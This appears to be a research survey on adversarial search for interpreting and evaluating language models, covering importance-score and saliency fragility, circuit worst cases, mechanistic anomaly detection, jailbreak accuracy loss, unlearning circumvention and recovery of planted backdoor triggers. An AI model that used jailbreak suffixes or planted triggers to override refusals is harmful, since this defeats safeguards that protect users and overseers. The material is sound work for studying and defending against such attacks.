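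The reduction usually left one or two words that made no sense. For example, one passage describes how the inventor Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People answering questions about such passages scored 81 out of 100 on the full questions and 32 on the reduced ones. They also found the reduced questions hardly more sensible than questions with words deleted at random.

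In another example, a passage says where two American football teams practised, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. "Broncos" had the lowest importance score, so the procedure removed it first. No one could then tell which team the question meant, but the model remained about 90 per cent confident in the right answer. Feng and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the model, not in the importance score. The low score was correct because the model hardly used the word. The mistake was the natural assumption that the model got the right answer by working out which team the question was about.

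Importance scores can also change abruptly. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the procedure removed one other word. A score that is accurate for one wording may therefore be useless after a small change to the input.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models to be uncertain about the reduced questions. Reduction now stopped at an average of 5.0 words for questions about passages, up from 2.3, and accuracy on complete questions stayed about the same. How well a model answers complete questions therefore doesn't show how it will respond to fragments. These were small, specialised models from 2018, but Rakotonirina and colleagues later found that a language model's continuation also often stays the same when most of an ordinary prompt is removed.

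A *saliency map* is the image equivalent of word importance. It marks the pixels that most affect the predicted class's score when changed slightly. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to an image that altered the map but not the predicted label. In one photograph, they moved the marked region from a lorry to a cloud above it, and the network still identified the lorry. Across 512 photographs, even random changes of up to 8 per pixel (presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255) left the original and altered maps sharing less than 30 per cent of their 1,000 most salient pixels. Changes chosen by the search disrupted the maps much more.

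A network with two input pixels, $x$ and $y$, shows how this can happen. Let its score be the larger of the two. The inputs $(1.01,\,1.00)$ and $(1.00,\,1.01)$ are almost the same and both score 1.01, but the map puts all the importance on $x$ for the first input and on $y$ for the second. Each map is correct for its own input, because the score there depends only on the larger pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the maps of real networks also change because the networks' sensitivities do. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) supports this view by reporting that networks that resist adversarial changes have maps that reflect the structure of the image more clearly.

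### Searching for what a neuron responds to

Researchers can also use adversarial search to explain a network. To find out what a neuron responds to, they run the same kind of search for an input that activates it as strongly as possible. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) calls this *activation maximisation*. It differs from an attack mainly in that it targets an activation inside the network instead of an output.

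The method worked well on image networks, but tokens made it difficult to apply to language. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) kept the problem small by using inputs of a single word. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG to search over prompts of 12 tokens. If $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt $t$, and $\bar{L}(t)$ is the average loss per token of the prompt itself, their search maximises

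$$f(t)-\lambda\,\bar{L}(t)$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours more natural text. The search keeps the best prompt for each of eight values of $\lambda$, so a researcher can choose between readable prompts and prompts that activate the neuron more strongly. With a single prompt and $\lambda$ set to zero, the method is ordinary GCG.

One neuron in Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which activated the neuron strongly and would be hard to find by scanning ordinary text. These prompts suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. But this account covers only part of what the neuron does, because many other kinds of prompt produced activations up to 5. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples.

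The search was also unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron from different starting points, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. For a neuron in the third layer, even the prompts that activated it most had no clear theme and included list numbers, words for components and the word "depending".

A successful search is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning, because a search can also find strongly activating prompts for directions that no one has reason to think are meaningful. In another experiment, Thompson and colleagues picked 50 random directions in each of seven layers and searched for prompts that moved the activations along them. When the prompts could be unreadable, they generally moved the activations further than the best matches in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the prompts that activate a neuron most may not represent what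 it usually does.

### Features that change with one token

*ContextBench* (2025), a set of tests for such searches, recommends sparse autoencoder features as more precise targets than neurons. If each feature tracks a single concept, a small change that keeps a text's meaning should leave most features unchanged. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues used a version of GCG to replace or add one token in short texts, then compared the most active features before and after the change in two Gemma 2 models and a Llama 3 model.

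One token was enough to reduce the overlap with the original features to roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Aiming the search at the features of an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with them. The search could also switch off about 90 per cent of the individual features the researchers selected.

The abstract's claim that the changes didn't notably affect the model's own activations can't be literally true, because an autoencoder computes its features from the activations by a fixed formula, so the features can't change unless the activations do. The evidence for the claim is that simple probes could still detect broad properties, such as whether a headline was about business, and missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases than before. The researchers also read some of the models' own summaries of the texts and found that the new token rarely affected them. The models therefore seem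 to have kept the general topic, but finer aspects of meaning may well have changed, since one word in a headline of five to ten tokens can matter a lot.

Li and colleagues also had a language model replace one word with a synonym. This left about 70 per cent of the most active features in place and never switched any of the selected features on or off. The list of most active features is thus somewhat unstable even under ordinary rewording, while individual features were stable except when a search was used to find tokens that would change them. A label such as "business" may therefore describe a feature well for ordinary text but fail for tokens chosen in this way. In the experiments on suffixes, a harm feature may become less active because the model has stopped representing the harm, or only because the suffix has disturbed that feature's activation.

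### Circuits in the worst case

A *circuit* is a small set of a network's components that supposedly performs a particular task. To test one, researchers run the network on a sentence and replace the activations outside the circuit with those from another sentence. If the explanation is right, the network's predictions should stay nearly the same. Researchers have mostly reported how closely the predictions match on average.

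uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases for three published circuits. One works out who receives something, so that "Mary" should follow "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to". Another completes a range of years, such as "from 1741 to 17", with a later year. The third names the next parameter in the documentation of a computer function. For each task they combined 1,000 sentences with 1,000 replacement sentences and measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the whole model and those of the circuit.

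| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Next parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

Even the averages are high, since a divergence of 5 means a typical prediction is about 150 times less probable under the circuit. They are high partly because the test was harsher than earlier ones. In those, the replacement sentence for the recipient task differed only in its names, while here it could also mention a different place and object.

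The worst cases for the recipient circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the sentence is romantic. For the parameter circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement text, from which the circuit tended to predict the parameter "file". The years circuit did much better, and its most probable answer matched the whole model's even in its ten worst cases.

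None of these inputs came from an adversarial search. A sentence about a necklace belongs to the task that the recipient circuit is meant to explain, so the explanation is incomplete even for that task. The years circuit passed its test, but only on sentences that the researchers sampled from a fixed template. They show that with about 1,050 independent samples, one can be 95 per cent confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This bounds how badly a circuit does on nearly all inputs drawn in the same way. The bound doesn't cover strings that GCG would find, because they practically never turn up in such a sample.

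### Was it for the usual reason?

An explanation with a limited range is still useful if one can tell when an input falls outside it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is based on this idea. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally.) One would first explain what normally causes a model's behaviour, then check whether later instances of that behaviour have the same cause.

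In one of Christiano's harmless examples, a program draws pictures from coded instructions, and a network detects squares in the middle of them. The detector usually responds because the instructions included a square, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. Suppose the detector's score averages 0.1 over all pictures, and an instruction to draw a central square raises it to 0.9. A new picture also scores 0.9, which is 0.8 above average. If its instructions include the square, that instruction accounts for the whole 0.8, but if they include only four lines, the usual cause accounts for none of it and the method should flag the picture. The two pictures could be identical and have the same score, so distinguishing the two cases requires examining how each picture was produced.

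A model may process a strange input normally or an innocent-looking one abnormally, so strangeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an anomaly in this sense. A perplexity filter, however, responds only to how strange the text is.

Most behaviours have more than one normal cause. Christiano suggests picking a small number $\varepsilon$, larger than the share of the behaviour that bad causes could account for in the training examples. Any set of causes that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour could then be the complete set of good ones. Suppose cause A accounts for 98 per cent of cases, B for 1.5 per cent and C for 0.5 per cent, and $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent. Every set that explains at least 99 per cent must include A and B, but it can leave out C. The method therefore accepts a new case caused by A or B and flags one caused by C, which is a false alarm if C is rare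 but harmless.

The proposal depends on a precise notion of explanation, and Christiano acknowledged that none was adequate yet. A researcher at the center writes in a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that in 2026 the center has much clearer answers to most of the questions about finding explanations than it had in 2025.

### Models with two ways of answering

Experiments have used simpler substitutes for an explanation. *MAD research update*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes "quirky" models that the group trained to answer questions accurately when the prompt begins with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it begins with "Bob". The rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the same output can have two different causes.

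In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in this way, with 16 names of each type. They fitted anomaly detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both types. Most detectors measured how far a question's activations were from those for the easy questions. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob-like case as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

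| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was nearly perfect for arithmetic but close to guessing on some other tasks, and no detector worked on every task. The "best" columns are optimistic because the researchers could identify the best detector only after seeing the results. The city population figures warrant extra caution because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy Alice-like questions and for none of the hard ones.

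One detector for Mistral averaged 0.84 on questions where both methods give the same answer and 0.81 where they differ. In the first group, the answers alone cannot distinguish the methods. But the detector may have detected the type of name rather than the method. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with the longer lists, detection became harder on nearly every task, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied on the names.

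These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a detector can identify causes. Different activation-based detectors gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some of them, so they were probably all measuring how unusual the activations were. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, another account of work in this project, reports that methods designed to examine mechanisms did not consistently outperform those that use only activations. It also reports that adversarial images were fairly easy to detect, but the researchers didn't test the detectors against images optimised to evade them.

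### What counts as the same reason?

Better detectors would not settle which differences between causes should count. Christiano's main example involves a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the diamond appears on camera because no one has touched it. If a thief replaces it with a copy, the cameras show the same thing for a different reason, and the method should flag the case. But if a clever new defence stops the thief, the diamond also appears for a new reason, and the method might flag the defence as readily as the theft. In a comment on Christiano's 2022 post, a reader called Vaniver objected that in the typical important case, we want to do things for unusual reasons.

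Christiano tentatively suggests using two measurements, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When no one attempts a theft, or when the defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. When someone tampers with both devices, the readings still have a common cause, but it doesn't act through the diamond's safety. Two cases would then count as having the same reason if their causes act through the same intermediate event, such as the diamond being safe, whatever happened before it. He left open whether this can work with the messy explanations a real network would need. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan. However, *Returning to ARC*, an announcement by its executive director, still describes the aim as finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment.

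Whether a model responds to an optimised prompt for its usual reason depends heavily on which intermediate event is compared. If the event is a low value on the refusal direction, a model that complies after a jailbreak suffix does so for its usual reason. If the comparison also covers attention, the reason is unusual, because the suffix dominates what reaches the template tokens. Comparing all the activations would also identify the suffix as unusual, but it would probably do the same for the unreadable twin of "Describe the star formation process", since probes can tell such twins from natural prompts even when the twins only make the model write about stars.

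## What does an elicited output show about what the model has learned?

Even when an output has an unusual cause, its content may come from what the model learned in training. When the unreadable twin of "Describe the star formation process" makes a model write about stars, the string specifies little more than the topic, and the astronomy comes from the model. But when a string of 256 tokens makes Llama-2 print a random 15-digit number, the number itself comes from the string, and the model needs only the ability to print digits. Telling such cases apart requires working out how much of the output came from the weights and how much from the string.

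### How much a string can carry

Information theory gives an upper limit on the string's share. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, and a choice among 32,000 tokens carries $\log_2 32{,}000$, or about 15 bits. Twenty free tokens can therefore carry

$$20\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 299\text{ bits}$$

A random 15-digit number takes about 50 bits to specify. The 256-token string could encode more than 3,800 bits, many times what the number requires.

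Ordinary sentences take fewer bits to specify than random digits because the model already predicts much of the wording. If a model gives a text the probability $p$, specifying that text takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of one in eight takes 60 bits, about a fifth of what 20 freely chosen tokens can carry. A string of 20 freely chosen tokens could therefore in principle specify a short sentence by itself, whether or not the sentence is true and whether or not the model has encountered it before.

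The 299 bits are a limit on what the string could supply, and the amount it did supply may be much smaller. If one string in a million produces the target, picking out a string that works takes only about 20 bits, however long the strings are. Many tokens in optimised prompts are also replaceable. When Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position, a typical token had about 15 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. Such a position contributes roughly 9 bits instead of 13, and a position that accepts half of the 10,000 tokens contributes only one. (These sums treat each position separately, so they are rough.)

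Comparing probabilities gives a more direct estimate. If $y$ is the output, $s$ the string and $b$ a plain prompt, the string's contribution is

$$\log_2\frac{p(y\mid s)}{p(y\mid b)}$$

If the string raises the probability of a sentence from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, it has contributed 9 bits, though this figure depends on the plain prompt chosen for comparison. The figure also doesn't show whether the model had memorised the sentence. Nine bits are enough to pick one of 512 memorised sentences, just as a library's shelf mark can identify a book without containing any of its text, but they could also help to spell out a new sentence.

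"The model has learned this fact" can also mean more than one thing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in some context, such as after the passage that preceded it in the source text. It counts a fact as *known* only if the model can recall it however the question is phrased, including in reverse. A single optimised prompt can show at most that the model has encoded a fact, and only if the prompt didn't supply the fact.

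### AutoPrompt as a test of factual knowledge

Some of the earliest optimised prompts for language models were meant to measure which facts the models had learned. The usual test was LAMA, a benchmark of facts such as where Dante was born, each presented as a sentence with one word missing. BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words, gets a fact right if it ranks the correct word first. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model may miss a fact because of the prompt's wording, so any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model has learned. They collected and paraphrased prompts and combined the answers, which raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1 to 39.6 per cent.

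Shin and colleagues used AutoPrompt to choose the wording. For each of 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth, it used up to 1,000 example facts to find five or seven tokens to put between the subject and the blank. With the seven-token prompts, BERT answered 43.3 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 34.1 per cent with the best single prompts from the earlier work and 31.1 per cent with hand-written ones. The prompt for the position an athlete plays was ungrammatical but contained "striker", "baseman" and "defensive". Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

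They had taken two precautions to stop the prompts from supplying the answers. None of the example facts appeared in the test, and the search could not use proper nouns or any word that was an answer in the examples. The prompts were also too short to list the answers to hundreds of questions, since seven tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000 carry at most 104 bits. But a prompt can score well by favoring the most common answer, and picking that out of 1,000 possible answers takes only about 10 bits.

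Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether optimised prompts recall facts from the model or learn patterns from the example facts. They first measured how many test questions could be answered from the examples alone, without a language model. Always giving the most common answer for a relation scored 17.3 per cent on LAMA. For questions about continents, for example, the answer was Antarctica 72 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that also learned which words in a subject's name go with which answers scored 24.6 per cent. It got 62 per cent of the questions about manufacturers right, since it could learn, for instance, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. Keeping the test facts out of the examples therefore did not rule out learning answers from the examples, because the two sets shared these patterns.

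They then ran the prompt searches on a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned no facts. AutoPrompt scored 0 per cent. Their own method, OptiPrompt, which optimises a soft prompt instead of real tokens, scored about 20 per cent, almost entirely by making the network give the most common answer.

AutoPrompt may have learned from the examples despite its score of zero. On the real BERT, its prompts for six of the relations produced the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and its prompt for the office a person held produced "bishop" for every question. Perhaps the search needs a trained network to find such prompts. Very small changes in wording can also make one answer much more frequent. Adding "a" to the end of the hand-written wording "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5 to 50.9 per cent, although "bishop" was correct only 27.3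 per cent of the time.

Finally, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if the simple classifier could predict it, or if BERT could after they had randomised its weights or its token embeddings and trained it on the examples. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of prompt. (AutoPrompt's overall figure is slightly lower here because they tested its five-token prompts.)

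| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt outscored the hand-written prompts by 11.1 points overall but by only 2.4 points on the hard facts. Most of its advantage came from facts that could be predicted from the examples alone. BERT may have learned many of these facts too, since hand-written prompts elicited 41.5 per cent of them. OptiPrompt's lead of 8.7 points on the hard facts is better evidence that the prompts helped retrieve something BERT had learned. However, Zhong and colleagues warn that some of the hard facts may follow from patterns in the examples that their classifiers missed.

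Testing a model with an optimised prompt can therefore overestimate what it has learned, while testing it with an ordinary prompt can underestimate it. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models have learned more facts than even the best single template reveals.

Another experiment by Shin and colleagues tested more directly whether answers came from the weights or from the input. They gave BERT sentences that stated the fact in question, followed by an AutoPrompt prompt, and it answered 90.7 per cent correctly. Then they altered the facts, for example changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and counted "Yorkshire" as the correct answer. Accuracy fell to 56.4 per cent, even though they had rerun the prompt search on the altered sentences. A system built to extract such relations from text scored about 58 per cent both times. A good part of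 BERT's original score had evidently come from its weights rather than the sentences.

### Can the prompt be shorter than the text?

A prompt that quotes a text and asks the model to repeat it has to be longer than the text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use this to test whether a model has memorised a text. If $|y|$ is the length of the text $y$ in tokens, and $x^{*}$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model $M$ produce exactly that text, the *adversarial compression ratio* is

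$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^{*}|}$$

If the shortest prompt that elicits a 30-token quotation has 6 tokens, the ratio of quotation length to prompt length is 5. If the shortest prompt has 40 tokens, the ratio is 0.75. In their experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text from the training data as memorised if its ratio is above 1. They argue that if a prompt is shorter than the text it elicits, the weights must somehow store the text.

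A more common test gives the model the first part of a text and checks whether it continues word for word. Developers can easily make a model fail that test without removing anything from its weights. When the system prompt told Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations, the model refused to give one, but the search still found a few tokens that elicited the same quotation it had produced without that instruction. Without the instruction, adding two optimised tokens to a request for a famous quotation was enough to elicit it. One was "imper", and the quotation begins with "Imperfection", so the tokens contained part of the first word but not the other ideas in the sentence.

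To estimate the shortest prompt, the researchers start by running GCG with five tokens. If it succeeds, they try again with one token fewer, and if it fails, they add five tokens and allow more steps. They tested the method on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model whose training data is public. The search found no prompt shorter than its target for any of 100 random strings, or for sentences from news articles published after the model was trained. It found shorter prompts for 47 per cent of a set of famous quotations, with an average ratio of 1.17 across the set, and for some Wikipedia sentences from the training data, mostly those whose wording is common on the internet. Larger Pythia models had memorised more of the quotations, which is consistent with other definitions of memorisation.

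When ChatGPT paraphrased the quotations, the share that could be compressed fell to 11 per cent. Schwarzschild and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratio measures memory for exact wording, not ideas. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the underlying knowledge. The 11 per cent is also a problem for their claim that they never saw text outside the training data compressed, because most of the paraphrases were presumably not in it word for word. Perhaps the paraphrases that could be compressed stayed close to the originals.

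They discuss several other objections. GCG may miss the shortest prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low, and a failed search doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised the text. A random search without gradients did slightly worse but gave the same pattern across the four kinds of text. A request to count from 1 to 1,000 is a very short prompt that produces a very long output, but the model could be following a rule instead of reciting a stored text. They leave such cases aside because they designed the measure mainly for disputes over creative works. The threshold is also debatable. If they required the ratio to be higher than an ordinary program for compressing short texts achieves, far fewer texts would count as memorised.

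Counting tokens also ignores how predictable the output is. Six tokens can carry about 90 bits. A 30-token quotation also takes 90 bits to specify if the model gives each token a probability of one in eight. A model that predicts English well could therefore, in principle, produce a quotation it has never seen from a six-token prompt, giving a ratio of output length to prompt length of 5. The result on recent news suggests that GCG comes nowhere near this efficiency, but later searches are better. The best algorithm in *Claudini* could often force ten random tokens with a 15-token prompt, a ratio of 0.67. A ratio above 1 is good evidence of memorisation only if the same search fails to compress similar texts that the model has never seen.

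### When the search aims only at the opening words

The searches for compressible text and for exact sentences use the whole output as the target, so they can build information about that output into the string. A jailbreak search usually targets only a few opening words. Suppose a model has instructions not to discuss tides, but a suffix makes it begin "Sure, here is an explanation of tides", and it then explains correctly why most coasts have two high tides a day. The search's objective included nothing about the moon or the Earth's rotation, so that content must have come from the weights, with some guidance from the request.

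The case is even clearer when a suffix works on requests that the search never used. Zou and colleagues tested their shared suffixes on 388 such requests. A 20-token suffix can hold less than one bit of information per request, which is too little to encode even a yes-or-no answer to each.

The researcher can still add information by selecting among the replies. A model that guesses at random on three questions with four options each has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right. If it answers them 100 times, it has a 79 per cent chance of getting all three right at least once. A researcher who reports only the best set of answers has supplied the knowledge that the model lacked. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the reply, or the rule for choosing it, before checking the answers.

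This difference between targets also matters for the Harry Potter experiment, in which Cherepanova and Zou used whole sentences about the books as targets. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a model trained in the same way to forget the books, with an attack that aimed only at affirmative answers and used no information about the correct ones. The attack elicited 57 per cent of the correct responses before the training and 50 per cent afterwards, so the facts must have survived in the weights. The exact rates are uncertain because the chart that the paper cites for them shows a different measure, the share of compressible texts.

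### Are jailbroken answers less accurate?

Content that comes from the weights can still be wrong, since models also generate fluent errors. Checking the accuracy of jailbroken answers is difficult because there is often no agreed answer to a harmful request, and no unrestricted version of the model to compare with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. If $a$ is the original model's accuracy and $j$ is the accuracy of the answers that the jailbreak obtains, leaving out refusals, then the *jailbreak tax* is

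$$\frac{a-j}{a}$$

The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. With PAIR, which rewrites the request, accuracy fell by 91 per cent, so only about 8 per cent of the answers were correct. Adding an instruction to answer such questions after all did not affect accuracy, and showing the model many examples of compliant replies had little effect. The model therefore still had the ability, and particular jailbreaks caused the loss. In one example, the jailbroken model misapplied a worker's pay rises partway through a calculation and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20.

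A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. GCG and TAP, a method related to PAIR, obtained answers to the school problems about equally often but reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and TAP's reduction was among the largest. TAP rewrites the request, which can remove or obscure details of the problem that GCG's suffix leaves intact. This may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers had told the rewriting model not to change the core of the question. The loss of accuracy was also no smaller in a model with 405 billion parameters, and it didn't grow steadily as the problems became harder.

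In another test, Nikolić and colleagues relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. They reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs, and the model refused to answer most of them. To check whether strange subject matter alone caused mistakes, they also used versions about unicorns and other harmless but unusual things. With PAIR and TAP, the model answered more than 99 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

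Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on models from their own company, Anthropic, using five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent when allowed as much reasoning as possible. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 per cent on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on those that mainly needed recall.

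This trend may reflect the models' ability to read ciphers more than their tendency to refuse. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the question, and the weaker models often couldn't decode it. That could also explain why Nikolić and colleagues, who used no ciphers, found no benefit from size.

GCG suffixes caused almost no loss of accuracy in any of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested. But the researchers took the suffixes from an existing collection, used questions that the models would have answered anyway, and measured accuracy whether or not a suffix could overcome a refusal. The result shows that adding unreadable text to a question does little harm to the accuracy of the answer. A suffix that overcomes a refusal changes the model's activations much more and could also affect accuracy.

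Mistakes in a jailbroken answer are weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the jailbreak may have caused them. Correct answers to many questions are stronger evidence that it has the ability, as long as neither the adversarial string nor the selection of replies could explain them.

### Controls for a claim about capability

Suppose a model usually gets the boiling points of liquids wrong, but a researcher finds a 20-token prompt with which it gets many of them right. To show that the model had already learned the boiling points, the researcher has to rule out other sources for the answers.

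A researcher can search for a prompt using half of the liquids and test it on the held-out half, but the LAMA results show that this isn't enough if the halves share a pattern. If most of the liquids boil near 80 degrees, a prompt that makes the model output "80" will do well on both halves. The researcher should therefore also report scores for always giving the most common answer and for a simple classifier trained on the examples used in the search.

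A researcher can run the search on false or random targets to measure how often it succeeds when the model has not learned the target. If the search can make the model state 90 of 100 true boiling points and 88 of 100 false ones, a success is almost no evidence of what the model has learned. If the figures are 90 and 5, success is 18 times as likely for a true value as for a false one. The false targets need to be as fluent as the true ones, because random tokens are harder to force than ordinary sentences even when the model has learned neither. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers without forcing any output. They tested a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books, and its loss was still clearly lower on correct answers to questions about the books than on wrong ones.

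Another check is to run the same search on a model that never had the chance to learn the facts. A network with random weights is easy to obtain, but it can be too weak a test, as AutoPrompt's score of zero on such a network shows. The network lacks language as well as facts, so the search may have nothing to work with. A better test would use a model that had the same training except for the facts in question. *Counterfactual memorisation*, an earlier definition that Schwarzschild and colleagues discuss, compares models trained with and without a given text. They reject it as impractical because it requires training many models.

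The comparison is easier with invented facts. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. A researcher could run the same search on the model before and after such training. If the search succeeded before training, that success would have to come from the string, from general patterns in the answers or from luck.

Asking the same question plainly shows what the optimised prompt adds. If the model answers the plain question correctly, the optimised prompt isn't needed to show that it knows the answer. If the model gets the plain question wrong but the optimised prompt passes the other checks, the model probably encodes something it can't readily recall. If the model refuses the plain question, that is no evidence either way about its knowledge, so the researcher has to compare the result with a version of the model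 that doesn't refuse, or with harmless questions of the same difficulty, like the problems about unicorns.

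## Can a planted trigger be told from an accidental one?

Training a model on invented facts is a useful test because the researchers know what they added, and they can do the same with behaviour. A *planted trigger*, also called a backdoor or trojan trigger, is an input that someone deliberately trained a model to react to. Suppose a researcher trains a model to reply "The kettle is on" to any message containing the words "seven green umbrellas". A second researcher, who knows only the reply, searches for inputs that produce it. The search might find the planted phrase. It might also find an *accidental trigger*, a string of fragments that produces the same reply just as well, although nobody trained the model to react to it.

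### Recovering a trigger and forcing an output

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a contest at the NeurIPS conference, set this problem on a large scale. The organisers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and planted 1,000 triggers in each, ten for each of 100 target strings. According to the contest's CodaLab page, entrants received all the targets and 200 of the triggers, and submitted 20 guesses for each remaining target. They also had the weights of the original models. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which an ordinary sentence about investing one's income triggers a command that would disrupt a computer.

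The organisers scored the guesses in two ways. *Recall* measures how closely they resemble the planted triggers. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for a target and $X$ the set of guesses, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give it as

$$\mathrm{Recall}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}\mathrm{BLEU}(x,y)$$

where BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short sequences of words two texts share. If a target had two planted triggers, and the closest guesses scored 0.3 and 0.1, the recall would be 0.2. The other score, the *reverse-engineered attack success rate* (REASR), compares the text that the model generates after each guess with the target. A guess that looks nothing like a planted trigger can still get full marks on REASR.

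| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, original code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team, Straznickas and colleagues, tuned GCG's settings and changed its objective to concentrate on whichever target token the model was least likely to produce. They could then force every target on their own system, but their recall was no better than guessing. Maloyan and colleagues report that random sentences resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. Most of the methods in the table did worse, presumably because the planted triggers were sentences and the searches produced fragments.

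*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the gap between the two scores that such searches may be unsuitable for auditing models. It also conjectures that the gap grows with model size.

### Why the planted triggers didn't stand out

Most planted triggers had accidental neighbours that were better at producing the target, even though training had raised the target's probability after exactly the planted input. Straznickas and colleagues found this by starting GCG from the planted triggers. In the smaller of the two final models, the search found no improvement for about 33 per cent of them, compared with only 5.5 per cent in the version that the organisers had released for practice. Fifty steps reduced the loss on the target by 30 per cent in the final model and 70 per cent in the practice model. A search that minimises this loss will therefore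 tend to move away from a planted trigger even if it starts there. Several other objectives that entrants designed to favour the planted triggers also failed.

Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one target went much faster when it started from a planted trigger for an unrelated target, and sometimes needed only one to three steps. This may be a trace of the planting. They don't know why it happens, but they suspect that the fine-tuning connected the triggers inside the network.

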